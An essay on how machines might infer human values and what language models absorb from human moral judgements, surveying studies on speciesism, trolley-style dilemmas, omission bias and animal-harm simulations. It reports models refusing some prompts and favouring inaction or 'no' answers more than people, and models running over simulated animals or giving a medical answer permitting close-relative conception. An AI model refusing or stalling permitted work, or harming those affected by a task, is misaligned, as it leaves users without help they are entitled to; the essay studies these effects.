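Researchers cannot use any of these methods to observe how people react to every possible event. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine does not need to observe every reaction, because people value many things only as a means to other things. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone wants to avoid pain and injury.

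He writes the value of an outcome as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values outcome o for its own sake, and each Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose a woman values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. If she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent, its impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she also dislikes injections by 1, the value of getting vaccinated is 5. An ordinary learner might see her at the clinic and conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. A learner that used this structure could work out that she wants to avoid flu, and would predict that she will skip the vaccine if she becomes immune.

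The same approach could help interpret judgements about incest. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark only because she expects them to be hurt should change her mind if she becomes convinced that they were not, while someone who thinks incest is wrong in itself should still condemn them. Their initial answers are the same but belong to different terms in the formula. Telling the two reasons apart would be difficult, because in Royzman and colleagues' interviews, assuring people that no harm would follow did not convince them.

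Evolved responses are difficult for this method because a feeling can persist when it no longer serves any purpose. Reminding two people who grew up together that they are unrelated would not make them attracted to each other. A machine that treated their aversion as a means of preventing birth defects would predict that the reminder would end it. The machine would have to include the aversion in r(o), as something that matters to them in its own right, and it could learn that only from evidence about the feeling itself.

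Behaviour also depends on people's beliefs, which may be false. A man who takes anchovies from a shop shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. If a machine has learned that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably made a mistake and point it out. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a harder case, in which someone smokes only because he wrongly believes that it will barely affect his health. Even a fully accurate model of his wish and his mistake does not settle whether the machine should help him get cigarettes.

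## What language models absorb from human moral responses

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns most of its moral views from people, so its answers give some idea of what a machine picks up from human judgements.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict words in an enormous amount of text. Models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in that text (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*). Nobody has to tell a model that theft is wrong, because people usually write about theft as if it were wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies that detected categories such as care and loyalty in models' internal activity, which suggests that models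 can learn these categories from text alone.

Developers then adjust the model in a second stage, called fine-tuning or post-training. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. A human moral response can therefore reach a model because writers express it, raters reward it or a developer chose it. A boy may develop a sexual aversion to his sister by growing up with her, but a model can learn only that people write about incest with disgust, or that raters dislike answers that excuse it.

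### Recognising speciesism and condemning it

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put together 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use. In one, the speaker praises a soft new pigskin jacket. The researchers asked 17 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong.

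The models condemned 49 per cent of the statements about fur, 38 per cent of those about hunting, 30 per cent of those about leather and 28 per cent of those about meat. This order matches Western attitudes fairly well, as we would expect if the models learned it from Western writing. But no people judged the same statements. Since most people eat meat, a survey of the public might find that people condemn fewer than 28 per cent of the statements about it.

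Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied with 59 per cent of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95 per cent of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Fine-tuning probably produced the refusals, since a model trained only to predict text would continue both kinds of sentence. The two groups match a familiar cultural distinction between animals that people eat and animals that they don't.

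Researchers also gave seven models tests that psychologists had used with people. The models' average agreement with speciesist statements ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3.6 for American adults. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, however, the models nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than American adults had shown.

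When the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities, none of the seven models had a preference, whereas most people favour the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, five of the seven favoured it. The same models that exaggerated people's preference in the other test departed from it here.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacities than to species, and that they save the human in the boat story because they assume humans have more of these capacities. The wording could also be responsible, because the chimpanzee story draws attention to mental capacities, which invites an answer based on them. The models' training data probably also included these published tests and what psychologists and philosophers have written about them.

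### Firmer preferences than people's

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave the driverless-car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like the visitors to the original website, the models generally favoured humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often more uncompromising than the visitors'.

Training on ratings could have this effect. Suppose 80 out of 100 people would save the human. A model that accurately predicted what people say would save the human 80 per cent of the time. But if 80 per cent of raters prefer that answer, a model trained to please as many raters as possible should give it every time. Training would then turn a common preference into a fixed rule, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

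In January 2026, Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reported results for 75 model versions, including some from the GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek families. Larger models were closer to the average human preferences, and the distance fell by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in size. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models.

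These results are weak evidence about which stage of training was responsible, because Takemoto mostly tested models that had already been through both stages. The measure of distance also combines nine preferences, so a model can move closer to people overall without moving closer on species.

### A stronger bias towards doing nothing

The best evidence about training stages concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

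The models also seemed more altruistic than people in nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, but 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that this depended on whether altruism required action. When someone hates a job that helps many people, for example, the altruistic choice is to stay, which requires no action. Models chose the altruistic option 99.25 per cent of the time in cases like this, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both kinds of case. Much of the models' apparent altruism may therefore be another effect of their preference for inaction.

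Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so changing "Do you leave?" to "Do you stay?" could reverse their advice. This bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the four models, compared with 4.6 in people.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained only on text showed neither bias, while the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. The third version, Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither.

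The text-only version might appear unbiased because it hardly understood the questions and answered at random, since such models often respond unreliably to questions. Centaur's results make this explanation less likely. They also suggest that the bias comes from what chatbot training rewards, since fine-tuning on other data did not have the same effect. Raters may prefer cautious answers, or developers may have asked for them. In either case, the rating process cannot by itself separate people's values from their biases, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified. This evidence comes from only one family of models.

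In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend can kill an injured deer to end its suffering. The friend waits for permission in the first version and will go ahead unless stopped in the second. Someone who wants the deer put down should say yes to giving permission and no to stopping the friend. A model that says no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

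The models gave two such answers in 6 to 55 per cent of pairs. When two models came from the same family, the larger one had a lower rate. The rate was 49 per cent for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11 per cent for the large one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose to act in both versions of 23 per cent of pairs, more than any other model. Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas likely to expose the bias and did not test people, so their figures do not show how much models exaggerate it.

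### When sparing an animal has a price

Two tests from 2026 examined how models act instead of asking for their opinions. In *HarvestBench*, by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a small amount of fuel. One set of instructions told the model that its score would depend partly on whether it behaved as a moral agent, but did not mention the treatment of animals. Another set did not mention morality at all.

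| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 99% |

Most of these models could evidently work out that a moral driver would spare the animals, but they applied the idea only when the instructions raised it. Even then, a small change to the instructions could alter the result. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 18 per cent of the animals with the full moral instructions, but only about 3 per cent when the researchers removed four lines about how the tractor works.

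All nine models drove the simulated tractor over wild animals more often than over farm animals, and over boars more often than over pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. A human farmer might do the same, but no people played the game for comparison. People run over animals in video games without thinking about animal welfare, so a model that often hits animals in a simulation is weak evidence about what it would do with a real tractor.

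The other test, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), asked ten models to book outings for customers who had not mentioned animals. A model that booked at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 only 19 per cent. The low scores do not necessarily show indifference to animals, because the researchers had made the harmful outing the best match for each request, and a human travel agent might well have booked it too.

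Differences between outings give some support to the idea that models learn such attitudes from text. The models almost always booked camel rides in Morocco but usually avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii. They were more likely to avoid an activity if a larger share of the public discussion of it was about animal welfare. The correlation was 0.58, but with only 13 scenarios the true figure could be anywhere from just above zero to almost 0.9. The total amount of discussion about welfare was a weaker predictor, as we would expect if models reproduce the most common way of talking about something.

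The models also avoided exploitation more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when the instructions described a travel company that cares about animals. A business can therefore change which learned attitudes affect a model's choices, without further training.

### Relatives, generosity and taboos

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. On average, the models answered more than 90 per cent of the time that reporting the crime was right and that they would do it themselves. But they predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the criminal was close to the witness.

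The models had evidently learned about loyalty, presumably from text, but gave it little weight in their own decisions. A comparison of differently trained versions of another model, OLMo, suggests that post-training may contribute to this gap, though the effect also depended on model size. Raters usually judge the behaviour of strangers, so they may reward impartial answers even if they would protect their own brothers.

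A model has no relatives to protect, so it is fairer to compare its judgements with people's judgements than with their behaviour. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared judgements and found that people's changed greatly when, for example, someone broke the law for a parent instead of a stranger, while many models' judgements changed less or inconsistently. The models seem to have absorbed public rules of fairness better than the partiality to relatives that these rules often restrain.

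Evidence on generosity is older and more limited. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models donated 39 per cent less when told to prioritise avoiding harm than when told to prioritise loyalty. Models also give up no money of their own when they donate, so their donations are closer to statements about how much someone ought to give than to the gifts of people who played the dictator game with a day's wage at stake.

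The closest evidence on taboos concerns disgust. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards disgust and then had them judge short stories, including those Wheatley and Haidt had used with hypnotised volunteers. The steering reliably made the models condemn more. The corresponding effect in people is small and may not exist, so models may exaggerate it. This may be because writers who call an act disgusting usually mean to condemn it, and models learn to associate the two.

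*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model's answer on reproductive medicine would have allowed conception between close relatives. The researchers blame the model's lack of lived experience and moral feeling. A simpler explanation is that the model failed to notice what its answer implied. Neither study shows whether models condemn a harmless couple like Julie and Mark. This would be hard to test with the original story, because psychologists have discussed it so often that a model might repeat their conclusions.

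### Wording, culture and evolution

Small changes to a question can alter a model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to do this. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. This is a serious problem for any result that rests on a single wording, including some of the comparisons with people, but less of a problem for tests that vary the wording on purpose, as Cheung and colleagues did.

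Models also represent some people's values better than others'. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures. A model whose answers match "human" preferences may therefore be matching the preferences of the people who write most of its training text.

Even if a model gave the same answer in every wording and language, that would not show that the human response behind the answer evolved, because people write about learned taboos as readily as about evolved aversions. A model trained on Western text could learn to disapprove of cousin marriage and sibling marriage in the same way, although the taboo on cousin marriage probably comes from the Church's ban.
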